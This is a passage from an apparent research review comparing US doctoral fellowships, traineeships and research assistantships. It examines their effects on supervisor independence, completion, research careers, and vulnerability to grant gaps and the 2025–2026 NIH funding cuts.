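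### Choosing or leaving a supervisor

Funding can decide which supervisors a student can work with. *Inequities and misaligned expectations in PhD students' search for a research group* (2023) describes a physics student who applied for a fellowship after learning to ask professors whether they had funding. Students have to take a professor's word that there is no money, so a professor can also use this as an excuse to turn someone away. A fellowship makes that excuse harder to use, at least while it lasts.

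Leaving a supervisor is also difficult for other reasons. *Data-Driven by Design* (2026), on physics graduate programs, lists funding among the barriers to changing advisers, along with personal relationships and lost time toward graduation. In the Dutch survey, PNN found that 12.9% of candidates had considered changing supervisors, but only 18% of those who wanted to change had done so. The obstacles included bureaucracy and fear of harming their careers, and a fellowship would do little to reduce either.

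GRFP fellows can take their award elsewhere, which should make leaving easier, but only while the money lasts. A student who falls out with a supervisor in the fourth year may be no better placed than a research assistant. Nobody seems to have compared how often fellows and research assistants change supervisors, or how many feel stuck with one. Universities could count the changes fairly easily, since they know who supervises each student and who pays them.

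### Working without the supervisor

Graddy-Reed and colleagues tested whether fellowships disrupt supervision by looking at the papers students wrote with their advisers. Fellows were 4.2 percentage points more likely than matched students who received honorable mentions to have published with their adviser, and they had about 0.17 more joint papers. The share of their papers written with the adviser did not change detectably, though the margin of error is about 6 points either way.

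Among students whose advisers had supervised both a fellow and an honorable mention, fellows were 7.4 percentage points more likely than honorable mentions to have published with the adviser. The two groups did not differ significantly in how many papers they wrote with the adviser or in what share of their papers these made up. Fellows also did not keep publishing with their advisers for significantly longer, once the researchers adjusted for student and program characteristics.

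These results are evidence against the idea that fellowships usually cut students off from their supervisors, but they don't show that fellows worked more closely with their supervisors. Fellows were more likely to publish at all (79% against 72% of honorable mentions), and that alone may explain their extra joint papers.

About 0.4 of the roughly 0.6 extra publications that fellows had were papers without the adviser. Fellows also had 0.07 more papers with no co-author, a large proportional increase because the average was below 0.1. This is some evidence that fellows did more work on their own, although the count runs for ten years after the award and so includes papers from after the doctorate.

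Papers written jointly with an adviser are a weak measure of independence, because authorship depends heavily on the customs of a field. In the same sample, 78% of life scientists had published with their adviser, compared with 34% of people in psychology and the social sciences. The head of a laboratory is often listed as an author even when a student had the idea and did most of the work. A student can also be the only author of a paper on a topic that the adviser chose.

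In *The independence paradox in scientific careers*, Xing, Sun and colleagues (2024) avoid part of this problem by measuring topics and collaborators separately. They studied more than 500,000 pairs of mentors and mentees in chemistry, neuroscience and physics. To identify topics, they grouped papers that later papers tended to cite together, then calculated the share of a mentee's topics on which the mentor had never published. A mentee who works on two of the mentor's topics and two new ones scores one half. Mentees who moved a moderate distance from their mentor's topics had the highest long-term citation impact. Those who published very often with their mentor tended to have lower impact, while those who worked with the mentor's other collaborators tended to have higher impact.

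Computer science students who write less with their advisers tend to do better later. *Should Young Computer Scientists Stop Collaborating with their Doctoral Advisors?* (Rosenfeld and Maksimov, 2022) sorted 3,401 researchers by how much they published with their adviser in the five years after graduating. Those who stopped almost at once averaged 2,311 citations, while those who carried on averaged 1,622. During the doctorate, the first group had written 49% of their papers with their adviser and the second group 69%, though both had published about the same number of papers by graduation.

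Neither study looked at funding. Both cover only people who kept publishing, so they leave out students who tried to work independently and failed. More able students may also find it easier to work without their adviser. The result on topics is the useful one for a funder, because it suggests that more distance from an adviser is not always better.

Learning to work without a supervisor is different from publishing without one. In *STEM doctoral students' skill development*, Grote, Patrick and colleagues (2021) asked students which skills their funding had helped them learn. They chose 35 US universities with large or highly ranked programs, and administrators at 25 of them sent out the survey. The analysis covers 719 students, of whom 302 relied mainly on research assistantships, 116 on outside fellowships, 147 on fellowships from their own university and 154 on teaching assistantships.

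Each ratio in the table is the odds that students agreed their funding had taught them a skill, divided by the odds for research assistants. If 60% of research assistants agreed, a ratio of 0.58 would mean that about 47% of similar fellows did, and a ratio of 0.31 would mean about 32%.

| Skill | Outside fellowship | University fellowship | Teaching assistantship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.11 |
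| Teamwork and project management | 0.37 | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| Training and mentoring peers | 0.31 | 0.73 (not significant) | 1.88 |
| Communication | 0.42 | 0.68 (not significant) | 0.95 (not significant) |

These estimates adjust for field, year of study, membership of a research group and several personal characteristics. Grote and colleagues prefer a version that also adjusts for how well students thought their funding matched their career goals, which makes outside fellowships look even worse. The simpler version is safer because the measure of career match includes whether the funding "offers skill development opportunities", which is close to the outcome being studied.

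Students on outside fellowships gave their funding less credit for all four skills, but this doesn't mean they were less skilled. Research assistants are paid to work in a laboratory, so they can reasonably say that their funding taught them to do research. A fellow might learn the same things in the same laboratory and see no reason to credit the fellowship. Nearly all outside fellows belonged to a research group (97%, compared with 93% of research assistants), so few were isolated in that sense.

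How students understood the question probably doesn't explain everything. University fellowships usually require no work either, but students who held them were much closer to research assistants on mentoring and communication. Grote and colleagues suggest that outside fellows may take part in a narrower range of their group's activities because they have more freedom. That is plausible, but the survey did not ask what students did in their groups.

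A test of students' work would be more convincing. Grote and colleagues describe one in which Feldon and co-authors (2011) scored research proposals written by graduate students. Students who both taught and did research improved more at forming testable hypotheses and designing experiments than students who only did research. A fellowship that frees a student from all teaching may therefore remove some useful practice. Nobody appears to have compared fellows and research assistants in this way.

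### Leading research later

Shibayama (2019), in *Sustainable development of science and scientists*, studied 162 professors and their 791 doctoral students in Japanese life-science laboratories. Students with more autonomy performed worse in the short term but better in the long term. Much of the early loss falls on the supervisor, whose laboratory gets less from the student's work and who generally doesn't benefit from the student's later success. Supervisors therefore have a reason to give students less autonomy than would be good for them. A fellowship might weaken that reason, since a professor who isn't paying a student has less to lose if the first few years produce little, but Shibayama's results concern autonomy in general rather than fellowships.

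*Early career training and development of academic independence* covers 188 Japanese life scientists who earned their doctorates between 1995 and 2011 and later supervised students. Of these, 46% said they had major responsibility for choosing their doctoral research subject. Scientists who had major responsibility for the subject, hypotheses and writing were 37% more likely to have become associate professors than those who had none. Responsibility for planning and performing experiments made no significant difference to rank.

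Having responsibility did not predict whether scientists later produced original work, which the study measured by looking for novel combinations in their recent papers. But scientists who had worked on an unconventional topic during the doctorate were 67% more likely to have published at least one original paper in the previous five years, though they had not reached higher positions. A funder who wants more original research may therefore need to encourage unusual topics, and not just let students choose, because they may still choose conventional ones.

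The study accounts for how much people had published before starting the doctorate, but supervisors may have given more responsibility to students who seemed promising in other ways. It also relies on people's memories of training up to 23 years earlier, and it includes only those who became university faculty. How much responsibility students had varied much more between supervisors than between fields. Supervisors who had been responsible for their own topics were also more likely to let their students choose. If that holds elsewhere, the choice of supervisor could affect independence more than the type of funding does.

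There is little direct evidence on whether fellows go on to lead research, apart from the extra grants that GRFP fellows won in the NORC evaluation. Graddy-Reed and colleagues found that fellows had 0.11 more papers as last author, a position that usually goes to the head of the group in laboratory sciences. But fellows published more papers overall, and the last position means something different in other fields. In Switzerland, SNSF's *Evaluation of Doc.CH* (2019) found that students with individual doctoral grants were more determined to stay in academia than people with other funding. The grant holders also believed they had gained experience in working independently and managing a budget. These findings are about aims and opinions, and students who apply for their own grants may be more ambitious to begin with.

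The effects of training can also take years to appear. Wang and Shibayama found in *Mentorship and creativity* that having a creative supervisor made no detectable difference to the creativity of students' work during the doctorate, but did make a difference afterwards. A study that stops at graduation could miss a similar delayed effect of fellowships.

No study seems to have followed fellows and research assistants from the start of the doctorate, recorded who chose the topic and designed the work, and checked who was leading a research group ten or fifteen years later. Combining the American results on fellowships with the Japanese results on autonomy would be a risky substitute for such a study. A supervisor who lets a student choose a topic has usually judged that the student is ready and may still give a lot of advice, whereas a fellowship can give the same freedom to a student who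 is not ready or whose supervisor has little interest in the topic.

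## Research assistants compared with fellows and trainees: completion and careers

Senior biomedical scientists in the United States have repeatedly proposed moving doctoral students from research assistantships to fellowships and training grants. They have worried mainly about the quality of training and the number of students, and less about students' freedom to choose a topic. But according to the most direct evidence on careers, biomedical graduates who relied mainly on research assistantships were more likely to go into research than those who relied mainly on fellowships or traineeships.

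### The case for fewer research assistants

In 2012, a working group advising the NIH director recommended putting a larger share of NIH-supported doctoral students on fellowships and training grants, and a smaller share on research grants. The group, co-chaired by Princeton University president Shirley Tilghman and NIH deputy director Sally Rockey, explained its reasons in NIH's *Biomedical Research Workforce Working Group Report* (2012).

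Outside reviewers judge the training a university offers when it applies for a training grant, and NIH can ask about graduates' careers, diversity and the teaching of research ethics. Nobody reviews how students will learn on a professor's research grant. NIH's budget doubled between 1998 and 2003, and the number of students on research grants grew with it, while the number on traineeships and fellowships rose only modestly. By 2012, for every student or postdoctoral researcher in NIH's main training programs, two to four others worked as assistants or associates on its research grants. NIH therefore had no influence over the quality of training for most of the students it paid for.

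NIH's working group also thought doctoral programs prepared students for careers most of them would not have. The share of biomedical PhDs in tenured or tenure-track jobs had fallen from about 34% in 1993 to about 26%. Almost a quarter did research in industry or government, and almost a fifth had science-related jobs that involved no research. The group wanted programs to prepare students for these careers too, and wanted training grant reviewers to value such careers. It also proposed limiting NIH support to six years for any one student, with an average of five at each university.

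The group's argument is mostly about oversight, and it did not show that research assistants were worse trained. It cited a 2001 NIH evaluation of people who earned doctorates between 1981 and 1992. In that evaluation, those who had held NIH training awards finished sooner than other graduates in their field and were more likely to become professors and win grants. But programs pick their trainees, so the gap could exist because they picked stronger students.

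NIH could also improve oversight by attaching training requirements to research grants, without changing who gets the money. The working group made a similar recommendation for postdoctoral researchers, that NIH require an individual development plan for each of them, whatever their type of funding.

Two years later, Tilghman and three other prominent scientists made a more radical proposal. In *Rescuing US biomedical research from its systemic flaws* (Alberts, Kirschner and colleagues, 2014), they argued for gradually ending the support of graduate students on research grants. They were more concerned about the number of students. Students and postdoctoral researchers do most of the work in biomedical laboratories, so a professor who wins a grant takes on more of them, and over a career trains many more scientists than are needed to replace that professor. The number of students then depends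 on how much research the government funds, and has little to do with how many scientists will later find jobs. If all students were on fellowships and training grants, federal agencies could set the number directly.

Alberts and colleagues wanted fewer people to start biomedical doctorates and laboratories to employ more staff scientists in permanent jobs. The NIH working group also favored more staff scientists, but on student numbers it asked only that the change in funding not increase the total.

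Foreign students cannot hold NIH traineeships. Alberts and colleagues accepted that the government would have to change this rule, because otherwise their plan would shut out many students who now work on research grants. *Maximizing the Scientific ROI from International PhDs* (2024), from the Washington think tank IFP, argues that scientific grants should be awarded on merit regardless of nationality.

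Professors also stand to lose workers. NIH's *Biomedical Research Workforce Working Group Draft Report* (2012) acknowledged that others had made similar proposals before, and that many had failed because of a lack of money and resistance from scientists. Reformers have not succeeded since then either, and doctoral students in the biological and biomedical sciences are still almost five times as likely to rely mainly on a research assistantship as on a traineeship.

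### Which graduates went into research

Blume-Kohout and Adhikari (2016), in *Training the scientific workforce*, examined the possible effects of the working group's proposal. They used survey data from US doctorate-granting biomedical departments and those departments' new PhDs to test whether more NIH traineeships and fellowships increase a program's enrollment, and whether graduates' main type of funding affects the jobs they take.

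When a program had more NIH-funded traineeships and fellowships, its total graduate enrollment rose significantly, especially among women. But graduates who had relied mainly on research assistantships were more likely than former trainees and fellows to take research-focused jobs in the United States. The difference from fellows was 4.6 to 11 percentage points, according to *Illuminating systematic differences in no job offers for STEM doctoral recipients*. Blume-Kohout and Adhikari warned that the proposed changes could therefore unintentionally reduce the scientific workforce.

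Programs choose which students get traineeships, and stronger programs win more training grants, so a simple comparison of research assistants with trainees would not show whether the type of funding caused any difference between them. Blume-Kohout and Adhikari therefore used instrumental variables.

The outside influence here might be a decision by Congress to give one branch of NIH more money for research grants, which lets programs that specialize in that branch's diseases hire more research assistants. An estimate based on such changes applies to students whose funding depends on what NIH does, the people a reform would affect.

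Research funding can also affect graduates' careers in other ways, which complicates the comparison. In *Are Graduate Students Rational?*, Blume-Kohout and Clack (2013) found that the doubling of NIH's budget paid for more research assistants and also raised wages and employment for biomedical scientists. A student who got an assistantship because of the extra money might also have graduated when more research jobs were available.

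Comparing programs in the same year would account for national changes in the job market, but not local ones. For example, a professor who wins a large grant can hire a student as a research assistant and later use the same grant to keep the student on as a postdoctoral researcher. The student would then go into research because of the grant, and might have done so even after holding a fellowship in that laboratory instead.

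If the way students were funded did cause the difference, one plausible reason is that research assistants spend their paid time on a professor's project, which may give them more of the skills and contacts that lead to research jobs. This would fit with the survey by Grote and colleagues, in which research assistants gave their funding more credit than fellows did for teaching them to do research and work in a team.

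The enrollment result suggests another explanation. If additional traineeships attract people who would not otherwise have started a doctorate, those people may be less committed to research than the other students. Suppose a program produces 100 graduates, 60 of whom take research jobs. New traineeships then add 15 graduates, 3 of whom take research jobs. The share going into research falls from 60% to about 55%, even though the number of researchers has risen to 63 and nobody has left research because of the traineeships.

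This result would be much less worrying if a funder were adding traineeships to existing support, because the extra graduates could make up for a lower share going into research. But the NIH working group wanted to replace research assistantships without increasing the number of students. If the funding caused the whole difference, then for every 1,000 graduates moved from assistantships to fellowships, 46 to 110 fewer would take research jobs.

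The comparison also groups students by their *main* type of support, so some of the research assistants who went into research may first have spent a year or two on a traineeship and received the organized training that the reformers wanted.

Comparing students within one program has a similar problem. NIH's working group argued that a training grant can lead a program to offer the same courses and guidance to all its students. If so, research assistants in that program also benefit from the grant, and comparing them with trainees would understate the grant's benefits.

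### Foreign students and careers outside research

Foreign students, who more often rely on research assistantships, could account for a large part of the gap between research assistants and other graduates. Foreign graduates who want to stay in the United States generally need a job related to their degree, which in biomedicine often means research. American graduates can more easily leave science.

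To take an invented example, if 40% of research assistants were foreign, no trainees or fellows were, and foreign graduates were 15 percentage points more likely than Americans to take a research job in the United States, research assistants would be 6 points more likely to go into research even if the type of funding had no effect. That difference is within the range of 4.6 to 11 points. Foreign graduates could also have the opposite effect on the comparison, because those who return home to do research do not join the US workforce and would make research assistants look less likely to have research careers.

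An instrumental variable doesn't necessarily solve this problem. A program with more research grants can hire more foreign students, so its shares of foreign students and research assistants may rise together. The best comparison would include only citizens and permanent residents, who could have held any of these types of support.

Surveys of new PhDs record their immediate plans, which in biomedicine often involve a temporary postdoctoral position. According to NIH's working group, biomedical scientists who earned their doctorates in 2001 had a median age of 32, while the median age for starting a tenure-track job was 37. In chemistry the ages were 30 and 33. A survey at graduation therefore misses about five years in which many biomedical scientists find out whether they will have a research career.

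Early differences may not last, and GRFP fellows' advantage in publications appeared only after graduate school. A fellow who starts slowly might catch up with a research assistant who moved straight into a related postdoctoral project. But the gap could also widen, since people who leave research at graduation rarely find it easy to return.

Whether a job outside research counts as a failure depends on what the funder wants. The reformers would often have called it a success. Alberts and colleagues wanted students to learn about careers in science policy, business, writing, law and education early enough to prepare for them. They cited a fellowship that places scientists in the US government for a year, after which about half have stayed in policy jobs. If training grants introduce students to other careers, fewer trainees may go into research because the training is working as the reformers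 intended.

Many students also lose interest in academic research during the doctorate. Blume-Kohout and Clack cite a survey in which 39% of life-science students early in their doctorates found a research-focused faculty career extremely attractive, compared with 33% of those close to graduating. A student who recognizes this loss of interest early and prepares for another career may be better off than one who takes a postdoctoral position for lack of other ideas. The NIH working group described the postdoctoral period as a "holding pattern" for many young scientists.

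Even so, not everyone leaves research by choice. Some people can't find a research job, and others may leave because their training was poor. To tell these cases apart, a survey would have to ask what job graduates had wanted and whether the one they took uses the doctorate. A funder that wants to produce more researchers should take the result seriously either way, because it loses a researcher even when the graduate is happy to leave.

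### Job offers at graduation

In *Illuminating systematic differences in no job offers for STEM doctoral recipients*, Kinoshita, Knight and colleagues studied how many people are still looking for a job when they finish a doctorate. Their data came from the national survey that almost all new PhDs fill in, and covered about 284,000 graduates in biology, engineering and the physical sciences from 1977 to 2016. They left out people on temporary visas, so differences between those graduates and Americans can't explain the results.

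The table shows the share of graduates in each group who were looking for a position and had no specific prospects. The last two columns compare each group's odds of being in that situation with those of research assistants, after adjusting for the graduate's university, year of graduation, gender, race, family situation and other characteristics. A ratio below 1 means the group was less likely than research assistants to be in that situation.

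| Field | Research assistants | Fellows | Teaching assistants | Adjusted odds ratio, fellows | Adjusted odds ratio, teaching assistants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 15.7% | 16.4% | 22.6% | 0.89 | 1.48 |
| Engineering (including computing) | 17.8% | 15.8% | 23.7% | 0.82 | 1.30 |
| Physical sciences | 15.5% | 13.6% | 23.2% | 0.77 | 1.42 |

For a research assistant in biology with a 15.7% chance of having no offer, a ratio of 0.89 means a similar fellow would have a chance of about 14.2%. The same calculation gives fellows an advantage of about 3 percentage points in engineering and the physical sciences. Teaching assistants were 4 to 6 percentage points more likely than similar research assistants to have no offer.

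In biology, fellows did slightly worse than research assistants before the adjustment and slightly better after it. This is probably because fellowships went disproportionately to groups that had more trouble finding jobs. Around 60% of Black and Hispanic biology graduates had relied mainly on fellowships, compared with 36% of white graduates. The share was 43% among women and 35% among men. Women and Black and Hispanic graduates were also more likely to have no offers. Selection can therefore make fellows look worse as well as better, so a raw comparison with research assistants could hide a benefit of fellowships.

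Kinoshita and colleagues also found that the gender gap in job offers was wider among fellows than among research assistants in both biology and engineering. In biology, 19.3% of women who had relied on fellowships had no offer, compared with 13.6% of men. Among research assistants, the figures were 18.3% and 13.8%. Blume-Kohout and Adhikari found that fellowships and traineeships bring more women into doctoral programs, but a funder concerned about women's careers would also want to know about this gap in job offers.

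The adjustment can't remove every difference between the groups, because the survey doesn't record grades, test scores or research ability. Fellowship panels choose strong applicants, which could explain a gap of 1 to 3 points. Professors choose research assistants too, and students whom no professor has hired may have to keep teaching, so selection probably explains some of the larger gap for teaching assistants. The researchers also adjusted for how long the doctorate took. If a fellowship helps people find jobs partly by letting them finish sooner, this adjustment removes some of its effect from the estimate.

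Most graduates who have no offer at graduation find work within three years. Kinoshita and colleagues linked nearly 20,000 graduates to a later survey and found that 8.9% of those without offers were not working within three years, compared with 4.1% of everyone else.

Fellows can be more likely than research assistants to have a job offer and still be less likely to have a research job, because some of them take jobs outside research, such as at consulting firms. The two studies also cover different people. Blume-Kohout and Adhikari studied only biomedicine, and the job-offer study has no separate category for traineeships, so its results can't be separated out for students on training grants. Together, the studies suggest that fellows have little trouble finding work and that those who leave research often have another job to go to.

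### Finishing the degree

Ehrenberg and Mavros (1995), in *Do Doctoral Students' Financial Support Patterns Affect Their Times-to-Degree and Completion Probabilities?*, used records of everyone who entered doctoral programs in four fields at one large university over 25 years. They estimated how the type of funding a student received changed the chances that the student would finish, drop out or continue in a given year.

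Students with fellowships or research assistantships were more likely to finish, and finished sooner, than those who had teaching assistantships or tuition waivers or who paid for themselves. Funding made much more difference to whether students finished than to how long they took. The GRFP evaluations similarly found a small gain in completion and little or no gain in speed. The results also suggest that research assistantships share some of the advantages of fellowships, perhaps because both leave more time for research than teaching does.

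As with jobs, selection is hard to rule out. Departments often offer fellowships to the applicants they most want. Professors tend to hire research assistants who have already passed their courses and shown that they can do research, and such students are more likely to finish anyway. The results also come from one university, and some of its students started more than sixty years ago, so they are weak evidence about the size of the effect today.

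Increasing funding across a whole field can have a different effect from funding one more student in a department. Blume-Kohout and Clack compared the number of biomedical doctorates awarded each year with the number of students who had started six years earlier. This completion rate was lower when a larger share of students had NIH support of any type.

They suggest several reasons. When programs have more money, they admit more students, and unless the number of good applicants also grows, some of the extra students are less likely to finish. Students who are close to finishing may stay longer if there is money to support them. More research money also creates more jobs, so some students may leave with a master's degree to take one. The NIH working group's proposed limits on years of support would address the second problem but not the others.

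This result comes from national totals for about a dozen years, which are few observations for separating so many influences. Some of the students counted as starting may never have wanted a doctorate. The result doesn't show that NIH money makes a particular student less likely to finish, but it is a reason not to expect a large increase in funding to raise completion as much as studies of individual students suggest.

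### Whether more funding produces more doctorates

The reformers wanted to change the type of funding without increasing the number of students. This would work only if research assistantships and traineeships had about the same effect on enrollment. Blume-Kohout and Clack found that each additional NIH-funded traineeship, fellowship or research assistantship was associated with about one additional new student that year. A 1% rise in biomedical scientists' relative wages was also associated with about 3.4% more new students.

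Because they counted all three types of place together, their estimate can't show whether one type attracts more students than another. But they cite a 2012 paper by Blume-Kohout and Adhikari, which found that additional NIH research assistantships raised a program's enrollment. The later paper found the same for traineeships and fellowships, so adding those while cutting assistantships should push enrollment in opposite directions. Total enrollment would stay the same only if NIH cut the number of assistantships. If it added traineeships and left research grants alone, it would probably get more students, which is the outcome Alberts and colleagues most wanted to avoid.

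In *Funding the U.S. Scientific Training Ecosystem*, Shvadron, Zhang and colleagues (2025) provide newer evidence on the total number of doctorates. They assembled data on nearly everyone who has earned a science or engineering doctorate in the United States since 1950, including who supported their training. The federal government was by far the largest source of support. To study how support affects the number of doctorates, they used differences in support between agencies and over time. If one agency's support grows while another's shrinks, for example, fields that depend on the first should produce more doctorates than fields that depend on the second.

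One study found evidence that an increase in government-funded doctoral trainees raises the number of doctorates roughly one for one. If universities had moved students from their own funds to federal funds, the total would have risen by much less. The estimate is higher than the 77 or 78 per 100 that Ehrenberg, Rees and Brewer found for the 1980s, but they counted enrolled students rather than doctorates, so the difference doesn't show that universities have become less likely to replace their own funding with federal money.

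In the GRFP studies, a fellowship raised the chance of finishing by only 2 or 3 percentage points. Those studies don't count any extra students whom departments support with the money that fellowships free up, so they don't rule out a one-for-one increase. If GRFP fellowships led to an increase close to that, an additional doctorate would cost far less than the $6 million calculated from the fellows' own completion rates.

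Funders can't use this result to choose a mechanism, however, because it is an average across types of support. The "trainees" that Shvadron and colleagues counted are doctoral students with any kind of government support, not only training grants. A new fellowship might add fewer doctorates than the average if it goes to students whom every university already wants to fund, and a new research assistantship might add more if the professor could not otherwise have taken a student. A graduate who goes on to run a laboratory also counts the same in the estimate as one who never does research again, so it can't settle the disagreement between the reformers and Blume-Kohout and Adhikari over what the extra doctorates are for.

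## What happens to research assistants when a grant is interrupted

Biomedical graduates who relied on research assistantships often went into research, but the surveys behind that finding cover only people who finished, not students who quit because the money for their work ran out. That risk falls mainly on research assistants, whose pay, topic and supervisor can all depend on one grant.

The usual NIH grant for running a laboratory, the R01, lasts four or five years, after which the professor has to apply to renew it. A student who spends five years in a laboratory with one R01 will therefore go through at least one renewal. Even a successful application can leave a gap in funding, because NIH can take 8 to 20 months to make an award and Congress sometimes passes the budget late.

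### Gaps of more than 30 days

Tham, Staudt and colleagues (2024), in *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps*, studied how such gaps affect the people in a laboratory. They used university payroll records to identify who was paid from each grant, then linked these people to US tax records on employment and earnings, to the 2020 census and to publications.

The researchers compared people in laboratories whose R01 renewal came more than 30 days late with people in laboratories that had no such gap. Professors with late renewals may differ from others, so the researchers compared how each group's outcomes changed over time. As an invented example, suppose the share of people not working in the United States rose from 5% to 12% in the interrupted laboratories and from 5% to 9% in the others. The interruption would then account for 3 points of the 7-percentage-point rise in the interrupted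 laboratories.

In laboratories with a single R01 grant, an interruption raised the share of people not working in the United States by 3 percentage points. This was a 40% increase, which implies a share of about 7.5% without the interruption. One reason to expect the most harm in these laboratories is that a professor with a second grant can often move a student onto it.

About half of the additional people without US jobs seem to have left the country for good, since they were also missing from the 2020 census. The increase in departures was largest among trainees, but Tham and colleagues don't give separate figures for the graduate students and postdoctoral researchers in this group. The effect on graduate students could be smaller than the combined figure suggests, because a university can give a student a teaching assistantship during a funding gap but has less reason to keep a postdoctoral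 researcher whose grant has stopped.

Foreign researchers probably account for many of the departures, because their right to stay usually depends on a job or a place at a university. Some may have continued in science elsewhere. In the study by Tham and colleagues, people who did not publish in a given year made up about 90% of the increase in nonemployment. They report this as the people who stopped working in the United States being 90% less likely to publish that year, which is easy to misread. Many junior researchers publish nothing in a typical year, so the figure is only weak evidence that those who left had given up research.

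People who kept working in the United States after a funding gap earned about 20% less than those in laboratories without one, and the drop was largest among people who were not professors. A graduate student's lower earnings could mean a worse job, but they could also mean that the student took longer to finish the degree and start a well-paid job.

In a conference presentation of the study, Staudt, Cheng and colleagues (2024) reported that the effect of funding delays on nonemployment was about a third as large as that of motherhood among people with doctorates in biology. They estimated that these delays accounted for 5% of all nonemployment among the research personnel in their data.

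The average effect on research assistants is smaller than 3 points, because many renewals arrive on time. If a quarter of them came late, for example, the average effect in laboratories with one R01 would be less than 1 point. But every grant in the study was eventually renewed, so the results leave out professors who lost their funding altogether. Their students presumably fared worse.

The study also doesn't compare research assistants with fellows. Following both groups in the same laboratories when a grant lapses would be a better test of whether fellowships protect students, but nobody seems to have done this.

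### Cuts to a whole field

Babina, He and colleagues, in *Cutting the Innovation Engine* (2023), used similar payroll and tax records from 22 universities, covering 2001 to 2017, to study larger cuts. They looked for narrow fields in which total federal funding fell by at least 40% in one year and later recovered. They compared about 1,300 people who had relied on those fields with 16,700 whose fields had no such cut.

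Each field's funding recovered within three years, but the people who had depended on it did not recover as quickly. Their own federal funding was about 28% lower after the cut. They also became less likely to work at a university, by roughly 15 percentage points compared with an average of 50%. That estimate covers everyone from undergraduates to professors. Babina and colleagues found no significant effect on wages, so many of those who left universities may have found reasonably good jobs.

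They do separate professors from a group made up of graduate students, postdoctoral researchers and research scientists.

| Per 1,000 people per year | Students and postdocs: average | Students and postdocs: change after a cut | Professors: average | Professors: change after a cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New high-tech companies joined | 2.5 | −2.3 (weak evidence) | 1.6 | −0.1 (not significant) |
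| Patents | 2.8 | +3.8 | 8 | +7.2 (not significant) |
| Publications | 180 | +12 (not significant) | 1,210 | −220 |

The cuts do not seem to have changed how much students published, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a fall of almost a quarter. It also covers only publications in a biomedical database, so it would miss most papers by physicists and computer scientists.

The increase in patents may reflect a change in who paid for the research. In fields that received any private money, private funding rose by 29% after a federal cut. Private funders often want to own the results, and more than 40% of the company-owned patents in the study belonged to a company that had funded the research. Across all researchers, publications on basic science fell by about a quarter.

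A research assistant could therefore keep a salary but end up on a different project, chosen to suit a company. This is an inference from the patents and publications, because Babina and colleagues didn't observe what individual students worked on. A student on a fellowship could more easily have stayed with the original topic, if the supervisor could still pay for equipment and materials.

All of these effects came from researchers who had not won a new grant shortly before the cut. Those with recent awards had enough money to continue, which suggests that long grants protect students even when a funder's budget is unstable.

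A longer cut can do more lasting damage. US military funding for university research fell by almost two-thirds by the mid-1970s and never fully recovered. Gross finds in *Retreating from Science* that universities later produced fewer PhDs. Early-career scientists who had military funding in 1970 were also more likely than their peers to leave universities, and many went to industry.

### The US cuts of 2025 and 2026

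Recent disruption at NIH has included canceled grants and delays. By April 10, 2026, NIH had terminated 1,392 grants with about $539 million unspent, although some later resumed. These figures come from the Congressional Research Service, as reported in the Chinese press article *美国博士新生骤降10%，特朗普动摇美国人才根基？* (周, 2026).

NIH still spent its full grants budget in the 2025 and 2026 fiscal years, but on fewer grants. The number fell from about 64,000 in 2024 to 58,500 in 2025 and 56,600 in 2026, according to the Association of American Medical Colleges' *Tracking Two Years of Change in NIH Funding* (2026). R01 awards fell by 24% in 2025, according to ITIF's *US brain drain threatens scientific and biopharmaceutical leadership* (2025).

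The delays in 2026 resemble the gaps that Tham and colleagues studied. The fiscal year began with a government shutdown that lasted until November 11. By the end of March, NIH had awarded 54% fewer new grants and competitive renewals than by the same point in 2024. By the end of September, the shortfall had shrunk to 2%, according to AAMC. The annual total therefore doesn't show that many professors waited months to learn whether they could pay their students.

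Universities responded partly by taking fewer new students. NCSES's *First-Time, Full-Time Enrollment in Master’s and Doctoral Programs Declined* (2026) shows that the number of students starting full-time doctorates in science, engineering and health fell by 9.9%, or about 5,000, between 2024 and 2025. The total number of doctoral students rose by 0.9%, or about 3,000, so the number of other doctoral students, most of them already partway through their degrees, must have risen by about 8,000.

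There is no sign that large numbers of existing students lost their places in 2025. Universities may have protected them by admitting fewer new students, although some students may have put off graduating because there were fewer research jobs. Enrollment figures don't record how many research assistants lost pay, changed projects or had to teach instead, and no national count seems to exist.

Grant interruptions don't explain the whole fall in new students. According to 周, the number of new students on temporary visas fell by 16.2%, compared with 4.4% for citizens and permanent residents, and the drop among temporary visa holders accounts for about three-quarters of the total decline. Changes in immigration policy probably discouraged many foreign students.

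Funding seems to explain much of the decline among American students. AAU reports that domestic applications rose by 3% while universities cut domestic admissions, which suggests that the decline came from a lack of places rather than a lack of applicants. In physics, first-year enrollment fell by an estimated 7–9% in fall 2025, and APS News (2026) reports that departments most often blamed lost or uncertain federal funding.

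Biomedicine is a partial exception, since enrollment in its degree programs rose in fall 2025, as Wosen reported for STAT in *Enrollment in biomedical degree programs rose last fall despite funding turmoil*. But universities made many of their offers for that fall before the full effect of the cuts was clear. For fall 2026, 55 large research universities admitted 15% fewer doctoral students than the year before, according to an AAU survey cited by 周.

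Getting into a program also doesn't guarantee a place in a laboratory. Many biomedical programs pay for a student's first year and then expect a professor to take over the funding. The 50 neuroscience program directors surveyed in The Transmitter's *Amid uncertainty, U.S. graduate neuroscience programs adapt* (2026) said that finding laboratories for new students was one of their greatest concerns.

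### Whether other funding is safer

Funders can cut fellowships and training grants too. The number of new GRFP awards fell sharply in 2025 before recovering in 2026, and at least one AI safety funder has paused its fellowship. NIH made fewer training and career development awards in both 2025 and 2026. AAMC's *Impact of NIH Grant Terminations* (2025) identifies these awards as a key area affected by the terminations. A researcher quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *NIH grant cuts hit women, early-career scientists the hardest* argued that smaller grants focused on training are especially vulnerable to sudden disruption.

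The effect on students depends on whether a funder cuts new awards or existing ones. When NSF offers fewer fellowships, most applicants can look for other funding before they start. If a research grant lapses, a student it supports may lose pay in the fourth year, with a half-finished dissertation that nobody else has money to support. Terminating a training grant can also affect current students, but the program's director can look for other funding for the whole group, and trainees' supervisors often have grants of their own.

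A fellowship also protects students only while it lasts, and the GRFP covers about half of a typical doctorate. Saving some of the money for later years would help.

Many universities cover gaps themselves, either with bridge funding (temporary money for a laboratory between grants) or by giving students teaching work. The effects that Tham and colleagues found are those that remained after any such help. Teaching also takes time from research, and the supervisor may still have no money for the experiments.

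### Ways to reduce the risk

Funders and universities can make assistantships more secure without turning them into fellowships.

| Feature | How it helps | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Paying for several years at the start | Later budget cuts don't affect the student | Leaves less money for other awards at first |
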